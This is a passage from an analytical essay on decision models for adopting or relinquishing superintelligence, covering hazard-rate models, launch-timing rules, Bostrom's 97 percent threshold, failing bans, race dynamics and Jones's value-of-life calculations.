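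Another reason is economic, and Thorstad considers it among the best. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare while survival becomes more valuable, so they should spend more on safety. Risk could therefore rise at first and then fall, as some economists think pollution does when countries get richer. Thorstad objected that an early version of this model, by Aschenbrenner, treated consumption as the source of danger, when the worst risks seem to come from new technology. He also noted that safety research can be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. And each country has an incentive to let others pay for global safety, so actual spending may be far too low.

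Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later model answers the first of these objections. In this model, technology directly increases the hazard, but a planner can reduce the hazard by giving up some consumption. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough, the planner eventually gives up so much that the hazard falls towards zero, even if the planner discounts the future. Civilization has a chance of surviving forever only if the hazard falls fast enough that its sum over all future years is finite. For example, a hazard of 0.01/(1 + t/100)² adds up to 1, which leaves a 37 percent chance of surviving forever. Without the square, the hazard still falls towards zero, but its sum is infinite and the chance of surviving forever is zero.

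That explains well why the danger might pass, but it assumes that someone makes sensible trade-offs for the whole world. It also doesn't settle whether people should use one particular technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner mostly study speeding up technology in general, and they stress that advancing vaccines while holding back tools for making pathogens could be safer than speeding up everything. A permanent ban on superintelligence wouldn't freeze other technology, so the hazard could still fall.

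Thorstad mentions only in a footnote the argument that AI itself might end the time of perils. Readers of a summary by Harris complained that this argument is the main reason many people believe in a time of perils. Another reader thought the omission was fair for a single paper, since it is far from proven that an aligned, almost godlike AI would fix everything. For the choice about superintelligence, though, this argument may be the most important one. If a safe superintelligence could enforce treaties for billions of years, h₁ might be tiny, but if it mostly gave competing groups better weapons, h₁ might be higher than h₀.

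### Evidence about future hazards

We have no observations of a civilization more advanced than ours, so arguments about h₁ rely heavily on general patterns. Sittler describes two. If only a few things can destroy civilization, such as pandemics and great-power wars, surviving for a thousand centuries would be strong evidence that people had learned to control them, so the risk should fall for those who survive. But if research is like drawing balls from a bottomless urn, and a few of the balls are deadly, each new technology adds a separate danger however well people manage the old ones. Even if the urn is finite, emptying it might require 500 technologies with a 1 percent risk each, and the chance of surviving them all would be about 0.7 percent.

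In the forum discussion *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one commenter argues that a temporary danger is no stranger than a permanent one. The commenter reasons that risk must have been low for most of history, or we wouldn't be here, so anyone who thinks it is high now already believes that something unusual has happened. Others reply that continued danger would be more likely if risk has been rising steadily, or if it changes rarely and suddenly. The discussion is useful mainly because it shows how little we can infer from these general patterns without detailed knowledge of the technologies.

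This uncertainty doesn't justify using a middling hazard rate. A commenter on *The discount rate is not zero* notes that a 50 percent chance of reaching a lasting safe state gives civilization a very long life expectancy, even if the alternative is early extinction. They cite the economist Martin Weitzman's result that the lowest plausible discount rate dominates over long periods, because futures with high rates soon stop contributing to the expected value.

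Suppose that success has a 10 percent chance of reducing the yearly hazard to 1 in 10 million, and otherwise leaves a 20 percent risk per century. The expected future is then about a million years, and p* is 91 percent if giving up the technology gives 87,000 years. If the chance of the lower hazard is only 1 percent, p* is still 13 percent. Averaging the hazards instead of the lengths of the future would give the wrong answer, because the average hazard is close to 20 percent per century in both cases.

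Defenders of the technology could easily overlook that the same reasoning applies to R. If people who gave up the technology also had a 10 percent chance of finding another way to reach the safer state, and otherwise kept the hazard of 1 in 87,000, R would be about 1.08 million years. That is slightly more than S, so no transition risk would be worth taking.

### Growth in the value of each century

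If value increases with the number of flourishing people, a civilization that spreads through space should become more valuable as it grows. In the simplest models, the value of the nth century is proportional to n, n² or n³. The cubic case has a physical basis, since a civilization expanding at a steady speed in every direction fills a sphere whose volume increases with the cube of time. Exponential growth in value could outpace the fall in the probability of survival under a constant hazard, but physics rules out such growth in the long run.

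When r is small, S in these models is roughly v/r for constant value, v/r² for linear growth, 2v/r³ for quadratic growth and 6v/r⁴ for cubic growth. Cutting r by a factor of ten therefore multiplies S by about 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, respectively. Growth makes survival more important because later centuries are more valuable.

To see how this changes the threshold, suppose that relinquishment keeps the value of each century constant with a 0.1 percent risk per century, so R is 999 centuries. If the growth starts at once, the exact formulas give

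| Risk per century after success | Constant value | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Never use | Never use | Never use | 59% |
| 2% | Never use | 59% | 99.6% | 99.997% |
| 0.1% | 0% | 99.9% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

With a 20 percent risk per century, success is worth only 2,420 times as much as the present century, even with cubic growth. Bostrom's figures for the size of a settled cosmos implied that success was worth 10³⁶ times as much as staying on Earth, but the continuing risk reduces that factor to about 2.4.

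Muñoz Morán finds the same interaction between safety and growth in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report for Rethink Priorities. He combined several patterns of risk with five patterns of growth and estimated the value of an action that reduces yearly extinction risk by 0.01 percent of its current level for five years. The results below are in years of a world as good as today's.

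| Growth in value | Constant risk | Time of perils |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0005 | 0.009 |
| Linear | 0.003 | 0.9 |
| Quadratic | 0.025 | 182 |
| Cubic | 0.34 | 54,600 |
| Logistic | 180 | 8,620 |

Cubic growth multiplies the value of reducing risk by about 700 if risk stays constant, but by about 6 million if the danger passes. Adding a second dangerous period later reduces the results by only about a fifth. These numbers measure the benefit of reducing risk rather than break-even probabilities. They still show why someone who expects both safety and expansion can reach very different conclusions from someone who expects only one.

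Even the time-of-perils figures may be far too low for someone who expects near-perfect safety after the dangerous period. A commenter on *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?* notes that the model keeps a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 after that period. At that risk, the chance of surviving a million years is about 10⁻⁴³. Civilization would probably die out before a ship could cross the Milky Way, so the model nearly excludes cosmic settlement by assumption. With a yearly risk of 1 in 10 million, the chance of surviving a million years is about 90 percent.

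Cubic growth may also be too generous an assumption. Thorstad notes that demographers expect the human population to shrink, and that steady expansion would require people to keep sending settlers in every direction for a very long time. The growth would also have to start soon to be worth much in a dangerous world. One forum commenter instead expects a civilization that wants resources to expand extremely fast and then run out of new places to go. They think logistic growth is a better model and would give a much larger prize than quadratic growth. On any of these models, diminishing returns would reduce the benefit of expansion, as they do for the number of star systems.

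### Whether settlements would share the same dangers

Space settlement could make civilization safer as well as larger. If one planet has a 20 percent chance of dying out in a century, ten planets with independent risks have about a one in ten million chance of all dying out in that century. Sittler calls such places "risk-independent islands". He notes that they would make long futures and large populations correlated, which makes S larger than it would be in a model that estimates the two separately.

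Even if settlements face independent risks, they will all eventually disappear unless lost ones are replaced. The expected time until the last of n settlements disappears is about (ln n + 0.58)/h, where h is the hazard rate for each settlement. With 10²² settlements and a 20 percent risk per century, that is only about 23,000 years, or 51 times the expected lifetime of a single settlement.

Civilization is much more likely to survive if settlements found new ones. Let b be the yearly rate at which each settlement founds another, and suppose that b is greater than h and space never runs out. Starting from n settlements, the chance that all settlements eventually disappear is (h/b)^n. If b is twice h, that chance is 50 percent for one settlement, about 0.1 percent for ten and about 10⁻³⁰ for a hundred. Civilization could then survive indefinitely even if every settlement were in serious danger.

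How much settling other planets reduces existential risk depends on whether some dangers can reach all the settlements. An asteroid that hits one planet doesn't affect the others, but a war or a misaligned AI could spread between them. Thorstad thinks a superintelligence able to take over Earth could probably also overcome a few colonists on Mars, and that terrorists who could kill everyone on Earth could probably carry their pathogen to other planets. He cites Toby Ord's estimates that the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century is 1 in 6 in total, but only 1 in 10,000 from natural causes. If these are roughly right, protection from natural disasters would hardly change the total.

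Spreading over many light years could eventually help protect a civilization. The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that if nothing can travel faster than light, such a civilization could have years to prepare for a catastrophe elsewhere. Thorstad replies that this protection is millennia away, which is too late to make the time of perils short. A larger civilization might also contain more people able and willing to destroy it. If one of them could start a disaster that spread everywhere, each new settlement would add to the danger.

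Dispersal can therefore reduce the risk only to the level that all settlements share. Suppose each settlement has a 20 percent risk per century, and a share c of this risk comes from disasters that would destroy every settlement. If continual resettlement makes up for all local losses, the expected future is about 448/c years. Giving up the technology again gives 87,000 years. With equally valuable years and no discounting, p* is 81 percent if c is one in a thousand, but if c is one in a hundred, the technology isn't worth any transition risk. Doubling the value of each year in the settled future would raise p* in the second case to about 3 percent, and settlements around many stars might raise it far more. But if c is one in ten, giving up the technology would be better even if the settled civilization were ten times as valuable per year as the one on Earth.

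## Models in which the decision can wait

The break-even formula compares using a technology now with never using it. People could also wait and use it later, so giving it up forever is the best choice only if it is better than using it now or after any delay.

Suppose S = 1, R = 0.5 and M = 0, so that p* is 50 percent, and suppose the risk of catastrophe today is 60 percent. Using the technology now is worth 0.4, less than the 0.5 from giving it up forever. But if 20 years of safety research would reduce the risk to 30 percent, and little else threatens civilization in the meantime, waiting is worth about 0.7, more than either option.

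More generally, let p(t) be the risk if people first use the technology in year t. People who survive until then face the original choice, with p(t) in place of today's risk. Using the technology in year t is better than never using it if p(t) is below p*, because life before year t is the same under both plans. Giving up the technology forever is therefore best only if p(t) is at least p* in every year that people might live to see.

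Someone who wants to give up a technology forever therefore has to argue that it will never become safe enough, which is much harder than arguing that it is too dangerous today. For superintelligence, misuse may support that argument better than misalignment does, because solving alignment wouldn't prevent misuse.

### Background danger against safety progress

Waiting gives safety research more time, but something else might destroy civilization first. In 2021, Binder published a model of this trade-off that Bostrom describes as minimalist. In it, humanity faces a yearly extinction hazard h for as long as it waits, while safety research reduces the transition risk p at a rate λ. A successful launch lets humanity achieve its full potential, and a failed one ends in extinction. The goal is to maximise the chance of success.

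The chance of surviving until year t and then launching successfully is e^(−ht)(1 − p). Consider what one more short wait does to it. Research reduces the risk by λp per year of waiting. Against that, civilization might die out first, at a rate of h per year, though this only matters in the cases where the launch would have worked, which are a share 1 − p of the total. The best moment to launch is when the two effects are equal:

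λp = h(1 − p), which gives p = h/(h + λ).

If the hazard is 0.1 percent a year and the transition risk falls by 10 percent a year, people should launch when the risk reaches 0.001/0.101, or about 1 percent. That would take 39 years if the risk started at 50 percent. The overall chance of success would be about 95 percent, compared with 50 percent for an immediate launch.

| Yearly extinction hazard h | Risk at launch if λ = 10% | Risk at launch if λ = 1% |
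|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% |

Slow research and a dangerous world both justify launching at a higher risk. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

He also worried about people who care mainly about their own survival. A government that saw a 1 percent yearly chance of being wiped out in a nuclear war would launch the technology at a 9 percent risk, even if humanity as a whole should wait until the risk was 1 percent. A new safety technique that reduced the risk from 15 to 8 percent could then do harm, because that government would launch at once when someone more careful would otherwise have launched first.

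The rule gives the best launch time only if safety progress is fairly steady. Suppose h is 0.1 percent, the transition risk is 5 percent, and research reduces that risk by only 1 percent a year for ten years and by 20 percent a year after that. Launching now gives a 95 percent chance of success, waiting one year or ten gives slightly less, and waiting 21 years gives 97 percent. Somebody who looked only a few years ahead would launch too early. Computer searches can fail in the same way. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, added pauses for safety work to an economic model of AI risk. According to a correction in August 2025, the original code had found local optima instead of the best pause overall. With the new code, some pause is worthwhile in certain cases.

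### The value of life before launch

Binder also concludes that if the hazard never drops below some positive level, people should eventually launch the technology no matter how dangerous it is, even if its risk stays at 99.9 percent forever. A civilization under constant threat will die out sooner or later, so launching is better if it offers any chance of lasting success.

This follows because the model gives no value to life before a successful launch. A civilization that never launches scores zero, even if it flourishes for a million years. In the break-even formula, R is zero, so p* is 100 percent.

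Suppose instead that each year before launch is worth v. With a constant hazard and no discounting, never launching is worth R = v/h. Waiting now has the extra benefit of more life before the gamble, and if S and M are the values of success and catastrophe from the launch onwards, the best launch risk becomes

p = p* × h/(h + λ).

The launch risk is the permanent threshold multiplied by Binder's fraction. If h is 0.1 percent, R is worth 1,000 years of ordinary life. If success is worth 2,000 such years and M = 0, p* is 50 percent. If λ is also 10 percent, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 0.5 percent. If the risk could never fall below 60 percent, giving up the technology forever would be the best choice, despite the constant hazard.

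When the stakes are cosmic, p* may be close to 100 percent, but in this example the highest risk at which it is right to launch is still only about 1 percent. At a risk of, say, 40 percent, it would be right both to reject a permanent ban and to refuse to launch.

### Timing for people already alive

Bostrom's 97 percent threshold came from comparing 1,400 years of life with 40. He thinks superintelligence should be compared to risky surgery for someone with severe heart disease, not to Russian roulette, since people who refuse to play Russian roulette are safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within a human lifetime unless medicine improves dramatically.

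A patient might do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon, and most of the paper is about how long to wait. The first timing model has the same structure as Binder's, but the yearly chance of an ordinary person dying replaces the chance of humanity dying out. That is 1 in 40 before superintelligence and 1 in 1,400 after it. If the risk of a failed launch falls at a rate λ, living people maximise their life expectancy by launching when it reaches

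p = (1/40 − 1/1,400)/(1/40 + λ).

If safety work removes 5 percent of the remaining risk each year, the launch risk is 32 percent. Someone who starts with a 50 percent risk should wait about nine years, which raises life expectancy from 700 years to 774. The best delay depends on the speed of safety progress in an odd way:

| Share of risk removed each year | Risk at launch | Delay from a 20% risk | Delay from a 50% risk | Delay from a 99% risk |
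|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 36 years |
| 5% | 32% | none | 9 years | 22 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

When progress is very fast, a short delay is enough. When it is very slow, many people would die during the wait for a small improvement, so it is better to launch at once unless the starting risk is extreme. Long delays make sense only when the starting risk is high and progress is slow but still useful.

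In this model, never launching is best only if the risk starts above 97 percent and safety work does almost nothing to reduce it. Even slight progress makes it best to launch eventually, but that may make no difference to anyone now alive. If the risk started at 99 percent and fell by one ten-thousandth of its value each year, the formula gives a wait of about 230 years, after which only about one in 300 of those now living would still be alive.

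Bostrom then adds discounting, better lives and diminishing returns to extra years. His medium case discounts future life at 3 percent a year and assumes that life after success is twice as good. For diminishing returns, he uses a curvature of 0.26, a typical figure from health economics. The value of a life then rises with its discounted, quality-adjusted length to the power 0.74. Doubling that length makes a life only 1.67 times as valuable, so someone with these preferences would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once.

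For a 50 percent starting risk that falls by 5 percent a year, his formulas give the following results as each assumption is added to the ones above it:

| Assumption | Risk below which immediate use beats never | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy only | 97% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 3% discounting | 44% | 15.3 years | 23% |
| Life twice as good after success | 72% | 5.7 years | 37% |
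| Curvature of 0.26 | 61% | 9.1 years | 31% |

The 97 percent threshold is much more sensitive to the model's assumptions than the best delay is. Discounting at 3 percent cuts the threshold by more than half, because most of the 1,400 years are too far away to count for much. In the second row, the starting risk of 50 percent is above the 44 percent threshold, so never launching is better than launching immediately, but waiting 15 years is better than either.

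Discounting lengthens the best delay if life after success is no better than life today. But if life would be twice as good, discounting at 3 percent shortens the best delay in this example from 8.5 to 5.7 years, because impatient people want the improvement soon. Further improvements in quality soon stop changing the delay much. Even if life after success were infinitely good, people who discounted at 3 percent shouldn't launch immediately at a risk above 52 percent, because it would still be worth waiting to improve their chance of success.

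Bostrom doubts that safety progress would be steady. Before a system capable of superintelligence exists, researchers can only study its weaker predecessors. Once they have the system itself, they can test it under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to help with the research. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about a year after that, and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This plan depends on a large burst of safety progress once the system exists, which he assumes rather than demonstrates, and on developers being willing to stop just when the system becomes most useful.

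Other medical advances would also change the timing. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 percent within five years without superintelligence, they could expect fewer deaths from a 50-year wait than from a ten-year wait today. Bostrom treats this as a variation on his main model, and critics said he should have estimated its likelihood and included it from the start. That criticism seems fair, particularly of the 97 percent figure, because anti-ageing medicine that doesn't need superintelligence raises R directly. If it gave people 400 years on average, the threshold would be 71 percent.

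How long a person should want to wait depends on how long they have left to live. In the simplest version of the timing model, if safety work removes 5 percent of the risk a year, the best time to launch is when the risk is 66 percent for someone with ten years left and 21 percent for someone with 70. Giving extra weight to the worst off would usually favour an earlier launch, because sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait. One exception is the view that about 70 years is a full life and further years add little, which would favour a longer delay because young people would have the most to lose from a failed launch. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people who express it have in mind the illness and loneliness of old age, which superintelligent medicine might remove.

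### What the 97 percent leaves out

Bostrom's analysis takes the person-affecting view throughout and leaves the impersonal view for future work, so it gives no threshold for when the value of a settled universe is at stake. That threshold would be far lower, because the yearly risk of death for a person is much higher than the yearly risk of extinction for a species. If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, living people who care only about their own life expectancy should launch once the risk falls to 19 percent. Replacing their 2.5 percent yearly risk of death with a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction lowers the threshold to about 1 percent. With the one-in-a-billion yearly loss from delay in his 2003 argument, it would be about one in 100 million.

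Even a little concern for future generations can lengthen the wait. One reader of the paper added people who would sacrifice a tenth of their life expectancy for everyone who might come later. With a 50 percent starting risk that falls by 5 percent a year, such people could wait about 22 years instead of nine, which would cut the risk at launch from 32 to 16 percent.

The same reader objected that the 97 percent rule would also justify killing people deliberately. Bostrom notes that the probability of doom in his model could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A 97 percent chance that everyone dies then counts the same as a certainty that 97 percent of people die and the remaining 3 percent live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find the second option horrifying. Yet the first is worse for anyone who cares at all about future generations, since the survivors of the second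 could rebuild. The reader argued that anyone who rejects the second option should therefore also reject the first.

Bostrom replied that his rule shows when launching increases life expectancy, and that he never meant it to show which risks are acceptable. The rule ignores diminishing returns and how benefits are distributed. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from letting technological progress continue. Even a lottery that gave everyone the same chance would leave a few people with very long lives and most with none, which some egalitarians would object to.

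The first part of the reply is right, but accepting it means giving up any claim that a 97 percent risk would be permissible. The distinction between killing and letting progress continue is less convincing when applied to the people who would launch the system, since they would knowingly impose the risk on everyone else. As the reader pointed out, the objection also applies to the more complicated models, because a 32 percent risk of universal death would count the same as killing 32 percent of people for the benefit of the rest.

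The rule also assumes that death is the worst outcome. Suppose half of all catastrophes left people alive for 1,400 years in conditions as bad as ordinary life is good. M would be −700, and the threshold would fall from 97 to 65 percent. The threshold could also rise, because Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. If survivors did well enough, the tolerable chance of misalignment could be as high as 100 percent.

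### Learning while waiting

Safety research can make a technology safer and also reveal how dangerous it was to begin with. Bostrom models this with a system whose initial risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Developers run a test each time research has reduced the risk by another fifth. A system with a 40 percent risk has a 40 percent chance of failing the test.

The average risk starts at 50 percent and falls to 40 percent by the first test. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers the average to 24 percent and a failure raises it to 64 percent. One test can't distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one, but it helps identify very risky systems.

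This can make a temporary refusal much better than a permanent one. Suppose S = 1, R = 0.7 and M = 0, so the threshold is 30 percent. At an average risk of 40 percent, using the technology is worth 0.6, less than the 0.7 from permanent relinquishment. But if the system has a 60 percent chance of passing the test, launching after a pass and giving it up after a failure is worth 0.6 × 0.76 + 0.4 × 0.7, or about 0.74, more than either choice made in advance. The test has no value if developers would launch even after a failure.

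Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study learning in an economy where each industry decides when to switch to a new technology. The new technology's productivity grows faster than the old one's, but it might turn out to have many harmful uses. If it does, some of the industries that have already switched can't switch back, and the harm is proportional to how capable the technology has become by then.

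Suppose the technology initially has a 20 percent chance of being disastrous, and the disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. The chance that it will ever happen falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without one, 3 percent after 40 years, and about 1 percent after 60. An industry should switch to the technology when the immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with a harmful technology. The least dangerous industries should therefore switch first, and most of the others should follow only when people are fairly confident that it is safe.

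In their numerical example, half of the industries that have switched to the new technology can't switch back, and a disaster does yearly damage of between one and five times an industry's output. If the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, against 2 percent for the old one, the best rollout takes about 40 years to reach every industry. If it grows by 3.8 percent, the best rollout takes almost 60 years. Faster growth calls for a slower rollout because a more capable technology also does more damage, and because its high growth makes a few lost years of use less important. When the damage is small enough that the new technology is worth keeping even after a disaster, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

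In this model, too, delaying the technology is better than giving it up forever. As long as no disaster happens, the estimated probability of one keeps falling and the technology's benefits keep growing, so every industry should eventually switch to it.

The result depends on people being able to learn about the danger without using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a disaster reveals itself at the same rate however many industries have switched. This is reasonable for some misuses, such as disinformation, which people might notice early. It is a poor assumption for a misaligned superintelligence, because 40 years without a disaster would be little evidence of safety if nobody had built one. People also can't assume that the danger from a superintelligence would stay within the tenth of the economy that used it. The model also measures all harm as lost output and assumes that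 the economy still functions after the disaster, so its 40 and 60 years aren't estimates of how long to delay something that might kill everyone.

Gans (2024) examines what happens when people learn by using AI in the real world. Such learning generally favours faster adoption because problems show up sooner, especially if people can reverse the adoption. Extinction can't be reversed, and nobody would be left to apply the lesson. Experience with weaker systems could still help people judge stronger ones, provided the dangerous behaviour doesn't first appear in a system too powerful to stop.

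### Bans that may fail

A ban meant to be permanent may turn out to be a delay. If the ban has a yearly chance g of failing, and humanity has a yearly chance h of dying out while it lasts, the technology arrives before extinction with probability g/(g + h). With g = 0.1 percent and h = 0.001 percent, that probability is 99 percent. The ban would last 990 years on average, which is a very long time in politics but a very short delay compared with the age of the stars.

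R then depends mostly on how safe the technology is when it finally arrives. Let p_L be the risk of catastrophe at that point. If catastrophe leaves nothing, and life under the ban is worth very little compared with success, then R = S(1 − p_L)g/(g + h), and the threshold for using the technology now is

p* = 1 − (1 − p_L)g/(g + h).

| Yearly chance that the ban fails | Chance that the technology arrives before extinction | p* if the later risk is 5% | p* if the later risk is 50% |
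|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.9% | 5% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 6% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 91% | 14% | 55% |
| 0.001% | 50% | 53% | 75% |
| 0.0001% | 9% | 91% | 95% |
| 0 | 0% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

In the top two rows, the threshold is very close to the later risk. The size of the universe has no effect on the threshold, because the ban changes when people take the gamble and at what odds, but doesn't stop them from settling the universe in the end. If the odds would be the same later, the ban only adds a small risk of extinction in the meantime.

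The thresholds near 100 percent that come from treating R as close to zero therefore hold only if the technology is the only way off Earth and a ban would probably outlast humanity, which here means lasting about 100,000 years or more. No human institution has lasted a tenth as long. This makes a ban on a dangerous technology look much better to people who care about the cosmic future, as long as the technology would be safer when the ban broke down.

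There are good reasons to doubt that the technology would be safer after a ban. Safety research might continue for centuries and solve the hardest problems, but a ban could also drive the work underground or into the least cooperative countries, and an exemption for national security could move it into military laboratories. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so the first people to break the ban could go from modest systems to very powerful ones almost at once. If the technology would carry a 20 percent risk today and a 50 percent risk in the hands of whoever broke the ban, using it today would be better.

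Bostrom also worries about the opposite failure, in which a short pause becomes a permanent ban. This could happen without anyone choosing it, if people decide to wait a little longer each time a launch date arrives. The people in charge might also always belong to an age group that would benefit from waiting a few more decades. He thinks the danger is small when a leading developer uses its head start to pause, since the pause ends once a competitor catches up. The danger is greater for a government moratorium, and greater still for a strictly enforced global treaty.

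These two fears partly cancel each other on the impersonal view. Suppose a pause would reduce the risk from 20 to 5 percent. If a hardened pause lasted forever and kept almost none of the value of success, the pause would be worthwhile only if the chance of hardening were below 16 percent. But if the hardened ban had a 0.1 percent chance of failing each year, and the risk were 5 percent when it failed, the pause would be worthwhile even if it were certain to harden. People alive today would see it differently, because with a 2.5 percent yearly chance of dying, each would have only about a 4 percent chance of living to see the ban fail.

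Waiting is also much less attractive to somebody who can't make others wait. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan points out that under standard investment theory, people should delay irreversible projects when the outcome is very uncertain. Yet the United States and China, he notes, are accelerating AI investment while acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe. He models this as a race in which each side tries to move before the other.

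A small change to Binder's model shows how strong the pressure can be. Suppose a careful developer faces a yearly chance c that a rival will launch first with a risk p_r of catastrophe. If the developer cares only that somebody succeeds, the best moment to launch is when its own risk reaches

p = (h + c p_r)/(h + λ + c).

With h at 0.1 percent and λ at 10 percent, a developer without rivals should wait until its risk falls to 1 percent. If a rival with a 50 percent risk has a 10 percent chance of launching each year, the developer should launch once its own risk falls to 25 percent. A rival that expected this would have less time to make its own system safe, and might launch sooner in turn. An agreement that stopped both could therefore be valuable even if it lasted only a few decades.

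## Economic models calibrated on the value of life

In his timing models, Bostrom assumed that life after success would be twice as good. Economists can estimate a similar figure from how people trade money against their risk of dying. People demand higher pay for dangerous jobs, for example, and pay extra for safer cars. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones used the value of a year of life implied by such choices to calculate how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth. The *American Economic Review: Insights* published a later version in 2024.

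### The price of a year of life

If people will each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, then 10,000 of them would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. It applies to small reductions in risk, and few people would accept certain death in exchange for $10 million.

Jones takes $10 million as the typical value of life for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left to live, or about $250,000 per year of life. He puts average consumption at about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

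A year can be worth more than people spend in it because the money that pays for food and shelter does much more good than the last few thousand dollars. If u(c) is the utility of a year with consumption c, and u′(c) is the extra utility from one more dollar, the year is worth u(c)/u′(c) dollars. As a multiple of consumption, its value is

v = u(c)/(u′(c)c).

If every dollar did as much good as the last one, v would be 1. The observed value is about 6.

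### Why yearly utility has a ceiling

Jones uses a standard utility function in which death is worth zero:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ).

The curvature γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With γ = 2, someone twice as rich gets a quarter as much from another dollar, and with γ = 3, an eighth as much. When γ = 1, the utility function becomes ū + ln c, which grows without limit as consumption rises.

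When γ is above 1, the second term is negative and shrinks towards zero as people get richer, so utility can approach ū but never exceed it. If average American consumption today is set to 1, then v = 6 makes today's utility 6 and the ceiling 6 + 1/(γ − 1), which is 7 for γ = 2 and 6.5 for γ = 3. The average American would therefore already have 86 percent of the utility that unlimited wealth could provide if γ = 2, and 92 percent if γ = 3. The ceiling applies to one person's utility in one year, so total value could still grow without limit if the number of people did.

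Suppose γ is 2, and someone can either keep today's average consumption forever or gamble their life for infinite consumption. They should accept a risk of death of up to 14 percent. Someone who consumes half as much should accept up to 29 percent, and someone who consumes twice as much only 7 percent. Jones therefore expects poor people to be more willing than rich people to gamble on AI.

### From utility to a threshold

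Jones first imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent for every year it runs, with a 1 percent risk of extinction each year. People should keep it running until v reaches the ratio of growth to risk, which is 10. With γ = 1, that takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is about 33 percent. With γ = 2, people should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 percent and the total risk is 4 percent. If the yearly risk were 2 percent, the ratio would be 5. Since v would exceed that from the start, people should never switch the AI on.

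His second model asks the break-even question directly. People either adopt AI permanently, with a one-time chance of extinction at the start, or never adopt it. If U is the total discounted utility of the future, then S is U with AI, R is U without it, and M is zero, so

p* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI).

To calculate U, let consumption grow at a rate g, and let b and m be the yearly birth and death rates. The population grows at b − m, while pure time discounting reduces the weight of each year at a rate ρ. The weight of a whole year's population therefore falls at D = ρ − b + m. With today's population and consumption both set to 1, adding up all future years gives

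U = ū/D − 1/[(γ − 1)(D + (γ − 1)g)].

The first term is what the future would be worth if everyone lived at the ceiling. The second subtracts their shortfall, which is smaller when growth is faster.

Jones sets ρ − b and m at 1 percent each, so D is 2 percent, and assumes 2 percent growth without AI. With γ = 2, the future without AI is worth 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325. If AI raises growth to 10 percent and causes no catastrophe, the future is worth 350 − 1/0.12, or about 341.7, so the break-even probability of catastrophe is 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9 percent. Infinite consumption, which Jones calls a singularity, raises the value only to 350 and the break-even probability to 7.1 percent.

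| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, infinite wealth is hardly better than 10 percent growth. Jones told Stanford GSB Insights (2024) that such fast growth would eventually make everyone as rich as Bill Gates anyway. When γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption brings infinite utility, so it would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that economists mostly work with values above 1.

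Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find a similar divide at γ = 1 when AI-driven growth adds to the yearly risk of extinction instead of posing a one-time risk. When γ is above 1, their planner accepts very little risk however fast the economy grows. When γ is 1 or below, the planner accepts much more risk, and the amount depends more on the growth rate.

The choice of γ therefore matters more than the difference between fast growth and infinite consumption. The blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) puts the measured value of γ at around 1.5. With that value, Jones's formula gives a break-even probability of 10 percent for fast growth and 17 percent for infinite consumption.

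### Why longer lives raise the threshold

In the last two columns of the table, AI also halves the yearly death rate, from 1 to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. D falls from 2 to 1.5 percent, and with γ = 2 the first term of U rises by 117, from 350 to 467, while infinite wealth could add only 25. Halving mortality would justify a 26 percent risk even if growth stayed at 2 percent.

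Jones explains this by saying that mortality and existential risk are "in the same units". The utility of extra consumption levels off, but an extra year of life is worth about as much as a year lost to extinction. People in the model don't care whether they die of cancer or because of AI, so they should accept some risk of dying because of AI to reduce their risk of dying of cancer.

Cutting the death rate to Bostrom's 1 in 1,400 would raise the threshold for γ = 2 and 10 percent growth to about 50 percent. This is still far below Bostrom's 97 percent, mainly because Jones discounts the later years of a very long life. The threshold would be lower if medicine kept improving without AI. For example, it would be about 19 percent instead of 29 if the annual death rate fell to 0.75 percent under a ban and 0.5 percent with AI.

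### Very low discounting

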